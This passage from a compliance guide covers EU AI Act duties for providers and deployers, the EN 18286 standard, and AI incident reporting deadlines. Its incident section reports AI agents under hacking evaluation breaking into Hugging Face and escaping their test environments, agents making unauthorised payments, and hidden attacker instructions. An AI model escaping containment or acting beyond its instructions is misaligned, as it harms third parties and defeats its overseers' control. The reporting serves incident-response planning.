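A high-risk system must be checked against the requirements before it goes on sale. For credit scoring and most other Annex III uses, the provider does this check itself. The Ghent company checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements, then confirms that it designed the product and monitors it as the documentation describes. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists the next steps, which are to draw up an EU declaration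 of conformity, add the CE marking and register the system.

Outside assessors called "notified bodies" assess two groups of high-risk systems. The first is biometric systems, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. The second is AI in regulated products, where the AI requirements become part of the assessment under the product law. A lift manufacturer, for example, goes through one procedure, usually with one assessor. There may not be enough assessors with AI skills at first, so the Omnibus lets bodies already approved under the product laws assess high-risk AI under certain conditions, provided they apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

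Security staff may be surprised that the Act lets a credit-scoring company assess itself, when even a voluntary ISO certificate requires an outside auditor. The Act relies more on later inspections and fines. An authority can inspect the file at any time, and the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. If the Ghent company had a turnover of €9 million, its maximum fine would be €270,000. This system works only if authorities have the staff to inspect enough files.

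A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a company wants to retrain its model every quarter, it should describe in the original documentation what may change and within what limits, so that routine retraining doesn't count as a substantial modification. The change approvals in a security programme are a good place to check whether each release counts as one.

### What the deployer has to do

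The bank in Porto has its own duties under Article 26, although it doesn't have to write an Annex IV file. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists the core ones. The bank must use the software according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, look after the quality of the data it feeds in, and monitor the results. If it sees a risk, it must stop using the software and tell the provider and the authority. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

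The bank also has to tell loan applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and a rejected applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Public bodies have to register their use.

Some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* lists these deployers as public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A warehouse company that uses AI to assign tasks based on workers' past behaviour has a high-risk system but does not have to complete this assessment.

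The bank's assessment has to cover six matters, which it could answer like this:

| Matter | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| Process | The score informs decisions on personal loans of up to €30,000 |
| Period and frequency | Three years, about 400 applications a day |
| People affected | Applicants, and others in their households |
| Specific harms | Newcomers to Portugal may not get loans they could repay |
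| Human oversight | A loan officer reviews every rejection of someone with a short credit history |
| If harm occurs | Applicants can appeal to a team that does not see the score; the head of lending can suspend the software |

The bank sends the results to the authority and updates the assessment when any of the answers in it change. Article 27 sets no retention period, so the bank should choose one. It would be sensible to keep the assessment for at least as long as the loans run, because a complaint about a five-year loan may come near the end of its term.

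### Where an organisation can reuse other work

Article 9(10) lets providers that must already manage risk under another EU law combine that work with the risk management the AI Act requires. An electricity company that builds AI to control its grid, for example, must already manage security risks under the EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity. It could keep one risk register and hold one meeting for both laws, provided the register also includes harm to people from errors that don't involve an attacker. Article 9(10) covers only risk management that EU law requires, but a company can also add AI risks to a register it keeps voluntarily under ISO/IEC 27001.

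Banks and insurers get more relief. If a bank builds its own scoring model, complying with the governance rules in EU financial law counts as having a quality management system, except that the bank still needs AI risk management, monitoring after release, and incident reporting under the AI Act. As a deployer, the bank can also meet its duty to monitor the system by following those governance rules, and Mishcon de Reya shows that the bank keeps the logs with its other financial records. Its files under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on technology risk in finance, should already contain the contract with the Ghent company. The Ghent company gets none of this relief because it isn't a financial institution.

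The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It is likely to cover the scoring software too, because the bank installs it on its own servers. The software counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the provider meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and the declaration of conformity under that act covers the security level in Article 15. The Omnibus copied this rule from the Cyber Resilience Act into the AI Act to make it easier to find. The provider still has to prove accuracy and robustness separately. The main duties in the Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027, nine days after those for Annex III systems, so one security file for both would make sense.

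Deployers can save work too. Since the Omnibus, the bank may refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment in its fundamental rights assessment, or copy them into it. It would probably still need to add the answer about newcomers.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that manufacturers don't have to meet the same duty twice. Machinery is now largely outside the Act's direct scope, and the Commission will add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules instead. Guidelines on combining risk and quality systems are due by 1 August 2027, four months before the first high-risk duties apply.

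### Article 9 compared with the AI RMF

| | Article 9 | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Mandatory for providers of high-risk systems, with fines | Voluntary |
| What it covers | One system, for its whole life | The whole organisation, and the systems it chooses to include |
| Which risks | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Harm to people, organisations, society and the environment, weighed as the organisation sees fit |
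| Limit on those risks | Only risks the provider can reduce through design, development or information | None |
| Remaining risk | Must be acceptable | Up to the organisation's own tolerance |
| Testing | Compulsory before sale, against limits set in advance | The organisation chooses what to measure and lists what it can't |

A company that has worked through Map and Measure for its scoring software has much of the material for an Article 9 file: the purpose, the people affected, the test limits and the results. But it would have to review every risk it had accepted. The AI RMF allows a company to accept a two-point gap between newcomers and others because closing it would cost too much, whereas Article 9 requires the company to reduce the risk as far as is technically feasible through design and be able to justify the risk that remains. The Commission's original 2021 proposal was even stricter,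 calling for risks to be reduced "as far as possible".

Even a complete set of Article 9 files would leave out the company's spam filter, its carbon emissions and the risk of losing customers over a scandal. It would also omit the bank's conduct, such as a decision to offer loans only in wealthy districts, because the provider can't fix that by redesigning the software. Article 9 does not apply to deployers, whereas the AI RMF is meant for users of AI as well as developers. It therefore makes sense for a group of companies with many AI systems to run the AI RMF, or ISO/IEC 42001, across the organisation and to add an Article 9 file for each high-risk system it sells.

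### The new dates

Secondary sources give different dates for the adoption of the Omnibus, perhaps because it passed in stages. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July, the day the presidents of both institutions signed it. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
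| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were on the market before these dates | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Older systems that are not for public authorities come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, a system's age is counted from when the first unit of its type and model went on the market, so a manufacturer that sells one lift controller in July 2028 can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the new requirements.

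This grace period is more useful for hardware than for software that changes every month. But neither the article nor the recital specifies whether retraining a model on new data is a significant change to its design, so the Ghent company would be unwise to base its plans on the answer it prefers.

### The case for the delay and against it

Officially, the date was moved because standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and the Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. The European Commission, which proposed the changes, pointed to problems that companies and others had raised in consultations throughout 2025. Without a standard, the Ghent company would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy meant, write its documentation accordingly, and perhaps rewrite it a year later. A manufacturer that needed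 a notified body might not have found one.

Critics, including digital rights groups such as European Digital Rights, saw the package as a retreat from protections the EU had already agreed. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities also voiced concern about postponing the high-risk rules while AI was changing so quickly. A person whom a scoring system wrongly rejects in 2027 still has rights under data protection, consumer credit and discrimination law, but the provider has no duty under the AI Act to have tested for the error or kept a file that would prove it. Companies that prepared for August 2026 also spent money that slower competitors could save.

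The grace period strengthens the criticism because the exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers. On a plain reading, the Porto bank could install an unchanged product from November 2027 and never have to carry out a fundamental rights assessment for it. The delay was only meant to give companies time to prepare, so it didn't need to exempt such systems indefinitely, although the original Act had a similar exemption.

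The practical case for delay is convincing for the parts of the Act that depend on standards or notified bodies, but much weaker for the rest. A bank doesn't need a European standard to keep logs for six months, tell applicants about the software or name the person who can switch it off, so the EU could have let those duties start on time.

The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards and guidance were available, and no later than the present dates. The final law fixes those dates, which makes planning easier. The duties will therefore start even if some of the standards are late again, unless the EU passes another delay.

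## EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act

EN 18286, a European standard for quality management systems, became the first harmonised standard under the AI Act in October 2026. A provider that follows it is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. A provider can also meet Article 17 of the Act with a system of its own design, but this is harder because it has to convince the authorities that the design is good enough.

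### How a standard gets legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly stated what a product must achieve and left the technical detail to standards. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI Act's standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. In February 2026 the European Commission explained the procedure to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

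| Step | What happens | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard on a given legal requirement | May 2023, replaced in June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts appointed by national standards bodies write the text | Working group 2 of JTC 21 |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments from anyone interested | Draft of October 2025 |
| Vote and publication | The national bodies vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard | Vote closed on 11 June 2026; published in July |
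| Assessment | The Commission compares the text with the law and its own request | Before the citation |
| Citation | The Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers but don't vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. The Commission uses a checklist for its final assessment. For example, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

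The presumption of conformity starts when the standard is cited, not when it is published. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the published standard on 30 July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard took legal effect on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. In the eleven weeks between, a provider could buy and follow the standard but got no presumption. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) had already described the standard on 23 July as "providing presumption of conformity".

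An authority can still rebut the presumption with evidence that a provider's quality system falls short. Article 17 does not apply until December 2027, so authorities cannot enforce it yet.

A provider doesn't need a certificate to rely on the standard. In *EN 18286*, slides from a BSI webinar, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) call certification "one potential avenue for presumed conformity". They also state that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment, which is wrong for deployers and for most providers of Annex III systems. BSI sells certification, so such statements are worth checking against the Act.

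### The missed deadlines

The Commission's first request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to The European Files. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline, and the Commission updated the request in June 2025. The two bodies also missed the new deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

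Slides in a 2025 Council of the EU document give the second deadline as August 2026 instead. EN 18286 is the only one of the standards that would have met it.

The same slides defend the delay on the grounds that the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, which is fair. The committee also had to start writing standards for a law that was still changing, because the Commission made its first request 14 months before the Act appeared in the Official Journal. If August 2025 was the real second deadline, it was unrealistic, because the public enquiry on the first draft did not begin until that October.

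### What EN 18286 requires

The essay-marking company with the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sells its high-risk software to schools in Ireland, so it will have to comply with Article 17.

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, uses "quality" to mean meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also counts customers' expectations. The company's software could therefore fully meet the EN 18286 meaning of quality even if teachers find it slow and ugly.

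Under the draft, the company lists the AI systems that its quality system covers and works out which legal requirements apply to each. It then writes a *compliance strategy*. For each essential requirement, such as risk management or human oversight, the company chooses to comply through a cited harmonised standard, a specification adopted by the Commission, another standard, or its own solution. The draft gives the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that uses a method it developed from a detailed risk assessment.

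The longest part of the standard covers the product's life cycle. The company turns the law into requirements for the software, tests each release against them, manages the data, writes the technical documentation, checks its suppliers and controls changes. After the software goes on sale, the company monitors its performance and reports serious incidents.

An annex to the draft covers consulting people about their fundamental rights. The marking company could ask parents and language teachers how a low mark affects a pupil who has just arrived in the country. The pupil might be put in a lower class for a year, for example, which the company's data scientists would not learn from the test results.

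EN 18286 is for providers, so a school that uses the software has no reason to adopt it. Providers whose systems are not high-risk can use it voluntarily. Naderi and colleagues reviewed the standard clause by clause and concluded that about 16% of it serves no purpose for these providers, because those clauses concern legal duties they don't have. The researchers recommend the rest as a management tool.

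### The requirements without a standard

EN 18286 requires a provider to have processes for managing risk and data, but other standards will specify what those processes must achieve. According to Naderi and colleagues, it does not replace an industry's own quality standard, and it is neither a procedure for assessing a product nor a risk management system.

| Draft | Subject | Article of the AI Act |
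|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Data governance | 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

The prefix "pr" marks a draft standard. All of these standards were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament, so none gave a presumption of conformity.

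The marking company can therefore get a presumption of conformity for how it organises its work, but not for the marks. If an authority asked whether a four-point gap between recent learners of English and other pupils was acceptable, EN 18286 would help the company show that it has a procedure for testing and approving releases. The company would need its own reasons to justify the gap, set out in the risk management file.

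The gap in cybersecurity is easier to fill, because a provider whose product meets the Cyber Resilience Act may be able to rely on that compliance instead. For the other subjects, the Commission could adopt "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In February it was not planning to do so, but it was considering guidance, which would help providers choose a method but would not give them the presumption.

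### Why the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 give no presumption

The AI RMF was never eligible to be a harmonised standard, because only the recognised European standards bodies can write one, and only at the Commission's request. A provider may still use the AI RMF as one of the "other" methods in its compliance strategy, but it has to show that the method is good enough.

ISO/IEC 42001 had a better chance because European bodies can adopt an international standard and offer it for citation, and they have adopted this one as a European standard. But the Commission examined whether it could serve for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, finding "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purposes of the two management systems.

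ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, and its general guidance specifies that this is the effect on an organisation's objectives. The draft of EN 18286 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, where harm means injury, interference with someone's rights, or damage to property or the environment. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had already criticised the international standards for tying risk to the organisation's objectives. In 2024 the JRC published a brief on the characteristics that standards for the AI Act would need.

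The two definitions can lead to different decisions about the same four points. If the marking company's objective is to keep its customers, and no school has complained, it can rate the risk as low. Under EN 18286, it would have to consider how many pupils get marks that are too low and whether anyone can undo the damage. The draft also treats being under 18 as relevant to the risk, and all the pupils are between 11 and 16.

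ISO/IEC 42001 does require an impact assessment that covers these pupils, but the company may accept the gap if its own criteria allow it. Article 9 of the AI Act gives the company much less freedom to do so.

### What a certified company can carry over

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The organisation and the way it manages AI | A provider's quality system for a defined set of AI systems |
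| Aim | Responsible development and use of AI | Compliance of each system with the AI Act, from design to retirement |
| Whose risk counts | The organisation's, informed by an assessment of the impact on people | That of the people the system affects |
| Controls | The organisation can exclude a control and give its reason | The law determines what the quality system must cover; the effort depends on the provider's size and the risk |
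| Evidence | Records that the management system works, sampled across its scope | Shared procedures, plus evidence for each AI system |
| Legal effect under the AI Act | None | Presumption of conformity for the parts of Article 17 it covers |

The difference in evidence matters most to a company with several products. If the marking company also sold a spoken-language test, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might sample releases of the essay software and only briefly look at the speaking test. Under EN 18286, the company needs requirements, test results and technical documentation for both products.

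Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between the two standards as high for scope, leadership, planning, support, document control, performance evaluation and improvement. This is BSI's own assessment, but it is plausible because these parts depend little on the product. The marking company can keep its steering committee, document system, training records and corrective action procedure. Its certificate already names a single product, so the scope needs little change. A company certified for "AI governance across the group" would first have to work out which of its systems are high-risk.

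For the remaining clauses, the company can reuse some material but has to add to it:

| EN 18286 | What the marking company has from ISO/IEC 42001 | What it has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy (4.4) | A list of legal duties | The chosen method for each essential requirement, with reasons where no cited standard exists |
| Communication with authorities (7.3.3) | A communication plan | A named contact for the market surveillance authority and a record of what the company sent |
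| Requirements for each system (8.3) | Design records for the marking model | A link from each legal requirement to a testable one, such as a maximum gap between groups of pupils |
| Verification and validation (8.4) | The test report for release 5.2 | Proof that the tests cover every one of those requirements |
| Data management (8.5) | Sources of the essays and the schools' consent | Procedures from collection to deletion |
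| Product documentation (8.7) | Instructions and limits for teachers | The complete Annex IV file |
| Monitoring after sale (9.4) | Monthly comparison with teachers' marks | A plan for each product, including how schools send back data |
| Serious incidents (9.5) | A procedure for AI failures | A way to decide which failures the law requires it to report |

The third row will probably take the longest. The company has a test report, but it wasn't written with the Act in mind. Someone who knows the law and someone who knows the model will have to go through the requirements together and agree on what each one means for essays. They should start before December 2027, because missing tests take longer to produce than missing policies.

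An auditor could check the result by picking one legal requirement, such as human oversight, and following it through the records. The company should be able to show the method it chose, the software requirement (marks can't be exported until a teacher has reviewed them), the test of that requirement, and data from schools on whether teachers review the marks.

### The dispute over how CEN and CENELEC write the standards

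Harmonised standards have legal effects, but private bodies write them, largely behind closed doors. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argued in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the system is ill-equipped for the risks of AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, has pursued the issue furthest.

In May 2025 the group asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of working group 2, which is responsible for EN 18286. The Commission replied that it held no such documents. Even the committee's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each member. CEN and CENELEC's rules also keep working documents internal, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who said what or whom the speaker represents.

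People outside the committee therefore find it hard to tell how much influence industry has. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports Corporate Europe Observatory's own count of 143 members, of whom 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be right if some of the independents are consultants. The questionnaire results are on the same closed platform, so outsiders can't check this.

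Standards bodies sell finished standards, so access to them is a separate problem. In March 2024, after two non-profit organisations had asked for copies of harmonised standards, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing them (Euronews, 2024). The Commission holds that this applies only once the Official Journal has cited a standard. By that reasoning, the public has had a right of access to EN 18286 since 14 October 2026, but has no such right to the drafts on risk or bias.

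CEN and CENELEC reply that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. They also say they have done more than usual to inform people, and point to a website and a newsletter about the AI standards. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers. Groups representing consumers, trade unions, small businesses and environmental interests take part in JTC 21. The small-business group leads working group 2, and according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

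The Commission also defends industry's role, arguing that writing tests for machine-learning models requires people who build them and that companies are the tests' main users. Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude every company that provides AI.

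That is a good reason not to ban people with an interest, but it doesn't justify withholding the names of their employers. The commercial argument doesn't justify it either. CEN and CENELEC may lose sales if their texts circulate freely, but not if they publish a list of committee members.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and issued suggestions. Her office published the request on 27 November (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development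 of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The suggestions will come too late for EN 18286. The Commission doesn't have to follow them, but if it does, they could still affect the standards on risk management, data and bias, where the choice of a test or threshold matters more to the people being scored.

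## AI incidents and the security incident plan

Under EN 18286, a provider should have a process for deciding which AI failures it must report to the authorities. Most organisations with a security programme already use an incident response plan to make such decisions about security failures, so it makes sense to use the same plan for AI failures. The plan suits most of the work, but many AI failures never trigger it.

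### How a security incident begins

The usual model for a security incident plan is NIST's SP 800-61, which dates from 2004. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), is a profile of CSF 2.0. The 2012 edition treated incident response as the work of a separate team, which usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the third revision spreads the work across the organisation. The CSF functions Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself.

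Monitoring tools record huge numbers of *events*, such as logins and software updates. Analysts look for adverse events and declare an *incident* when these meet criteria the organisation has set in advance. At the payroll company, one criterion might be "any successful login to a former employee's account". If that happens, the software raises an alert and an analyst rules out a false alarm. Most of the response starts only after someone declares an incident. The team then ranks the incident by risk (the guide advises against first come, first served), finds out what the intruder reached, blocks the account, closes any other way in, restores the systems and notifies whoever needs to know.

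The guide uses the definition of an incident in US federal law. An incident either endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority, or violates the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. Read literally, the second part of this definition could include unlawful discrimination by a model. But Nelson and colleagues limit the guide to adverse cybersecurity events, and an attacker is responsible in all seven of their examples.

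### Failures the plan misses

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, proposes two categories of AI incident. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", somebody attacks the AI, for example by poisoning its data or stealing the model. A security plan already covers this, although the responders may need new skills. In an "AI-induced incident", the AI's use or malfunction causes harm without a compromise of its security.

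**Wrong or unfair decisions**, such as Rite Aid's false matches, are the most obvious gap, because they involve no intrusion for a security tool to detect. The first sign is often a complaint to a shop manager, who has no reason to call the security team. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, lists discrimination, data drift and user error among the unintentional ways AI fails. To catch such failures, an organisation needs criteria based on harm, such as "three disputed matches at one shop in a month".

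The security incident plan partly covers misuse. If a customer uses a travel company's writing assistant to produce fake invoices, the customer has probably broken the acceptable use policy, which is enough to count as an incident under the federal definition. The security team may still miss it, because the customer logged in normally and the victims have no connection to the company. Raunak and Cihon's examples are more serious and mainly concern model developers. They include helping someone make a biological weapon and a government running hacking operations through many accounts.

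NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for an AI system acting beyond its instructions. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without breaking into anything. An attacker's hidden instructions could cause the same payment, so responders may not know which kind of incident they have until they investigate.

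Nobody knows how often AI failures happen. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the public AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, but the database can only include incidents that somebody noticed and made public.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face reported the intrusion first. The following week, OpenAI said its models were responsible (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, 2026).

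For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary security incident, and an ordinary plan would cover notifying affected users and customers, regulators if the intruder reached personal data, and the police if the company chose to. OpenAI's position was more unusual because its systems were the intruder, and most incident plans are written for victims. SP 800-61 advises organisations to have a channel for outsiders to report that one of the organisation's systems is attacking them. It gives much less guidance to an organisation that discovers such an attack on its own and needs to warn the victim.

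The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, which came three months after the break-in, fill this gap on paper. Their reporting stage consists of coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly, all of which is voluntary.

Legal duties to notify the government are patchy. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the US rule on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure was still waiting for White House review on 10 November. That rule is aimed at the organisations that suffer incidents. California requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The EU requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but a break-in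 counts as "serious" only if it leads to one of the harms listed in the AI Act.

Earlier reports inside OpenAI might have mattered more than any of these. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes how the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting criteria and severity scores for near-misses as well as incidents, which would give staff a reason to report an escape that did no damage.

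### NIST's May 2026 workshop

NIST had already started work on the problem. It invited AI developers, service providers, incident responders, critical infrastructure operators, academics and officials to its May workshop. NIST says the resulting report, IR 8621, identifies work needed in several areas, including evidence, information sharing and responsibility.

Responders can investigate a break-in by copying a disk, but to investigate a bad AI decision they need the input, the output, the model version, the settings and a list of any tools the system used. The supplier may hold some of this information and may have replaced the model since the incident. Running the same input again can also give a different answer. In March, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI after release, including for incidents.

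**Information sharing.** NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish sharing from reporting. Sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, meant to help others avoid the same failure. Reporting is formally notifying an authority of an incident that meets the authority's definition. Both are easier if everyone records the same facts, and NIST presented a planned international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, on the data to include in an AI incident report. Its developers have compared existing systems for reporting software vulnerabilities, faulty medical devices and unsafe consumer products.

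**Responsibility.** If an airline's chatbot invents a refund policy, the fault could lie with the airline's documents, the chatbot company's software or another company's language model. NIST IR 8621 calls for clearer roles for developers, deployers and users. Until NIST defines them, the airline should use its contracts to specify who investigates an incident, who keeps the logs and how quickly each company must notify the others.

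NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for attacks on AI and is considering new resources for model developers. It also plans separate recommendations on misuse and malfunction. Raunak and Cihon describe their scope as harm "particularly to national security and public safety", so a company worried about unfair loan decisions may need its own criteria for some time. The update to SP 800-61 isn't settled either, and Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked participants which real incidents would justify new guidance.

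### Serious incidents under Article 73

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. This requirement will take practical effect when the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

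- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

None of these requires an attacker. The word "indirectly" also means a provider can't avoid reporting just because a person made the final decision, as when a loan officer follows a discriminatory score.

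The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several countries. The first report may be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

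A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty. If a medical device law or an equivalent reporting duty already covers the system, the provider has to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

Article 73 also conflicts with security teams' habit of fixing problems at once. During its investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later efforts to find the cause. A responder should therefore save the model, settings and logs before changing anything.

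### Four sets of deadlines

An incident involving AI can also fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), NIS2 or the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Each law sets its main reporting deadlines but expects a report sooner if possible.

| Law | What triggers it | Who reports to whom | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider to the market surveillance authority | 15, 10 or 2 days after awareness | Completes the first report; no fixed date |
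| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The organisation in charge of the data to the data protection authority | 72 hours after awareness, where feasible | Further details as they emerge; affected people without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
| NIS2 | A significant security incident | Organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health, to the national response team or authority | 24 hours after awareness | Fuller report 72 hours after awareness; final report a month later |
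| DORA | A major technology incident | Financial institution to its supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after awareness | Second report within 72 hours of the first; final report within a month of the second |

The deadlines run from different moments, so a team that records only the "date of incident" can't calculate them. An invented example set in February 2028 shows the difference, assuming the limits stay the same. The bank in Porto uses a new version of the Ghent company's loan-scoring software, which is subject to the high-risk rules.

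| When | What happens | Which clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 February, 09:00 | The bank's security team confirms that an intruder has copied 12,000 loan applications and changed the software's settings | GDPR: report due Thursday, 09:00. DORA: outer limit of Tuesday, 09:00 |
| Monday, 15:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major | DORA: first report now due at 19:00 |
| Monday, 18:00 | The bank sends its first DORA report | DORA: second report due Thursday, 18:00 |
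| Thursday 10 February | The bank reports to the data protection authority, starts writing to applicants and sends its second DORA report | DORA: final report due 10 March |
| Wednesday 16 February | The lending team finds that the changed settings penalised part-time work and led to the rejection of 300 women who qualified for loans; the bank tells the Ghent company and the authority | Article 73: report due 2 March at the latest |
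| Thursday 24 February | The Ghent company confirms that the settings caused the rejections | None, but it must now report immediately |

The bank has no NIS2 reporting deadline because, for banks, DORA's reporting rules replace those in NIS2. An electricity company with the same intrusion would have had to send an early warning under NIS2 by Tuesday morning.

The start date for the Article 73 time limit is open to argument. A strict authority might say that the bank was aware on 7 February, when it learned that someone had changed the settings. The bank's best answer would be a dated record showing that nobody knew about the rejected women until the 16th. The bank's delay could also leave the Ghent company less time to report, since the limit may start when the deployer becomes aware.

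A faulty update from the Ghent company could penalise part-time work in the same way, without any intruder. No personal data would have leaked, so the GDPR reporting deadline would not apply, and the DORA deadline probably wouldn't either. The 300 women would be in the same position and Article 73 would still apply, but nothing would have alerted the security team. Somebody in lending therefore has to know that a pattern of wrongful rejections is an incident and whom to call.

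### The proposed single reporting point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single online entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, for incident reports under GDPR, NIS2, DORA and two other laws. It also proposed extending the GDPR reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. These proposals were in a separate bill from the Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026.

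Organisations would not have used the entry point until 18 months after the bill entered into force, so none could have been using it in 2026. An incident plan still needs each authority's own contact details and form. The entry point would also have solved only part of the bank's problem, because the bill left out Article 73. It would have changed where the bank sent its reports, but the bank would still have had to work out which law applied and when each reporting period began.

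### Records to keep afterwards

An auditor or regulator looking into the Porto incident would probably ask the bank and the Ghent company for these records:

| Record | What it should show |
|---|---|
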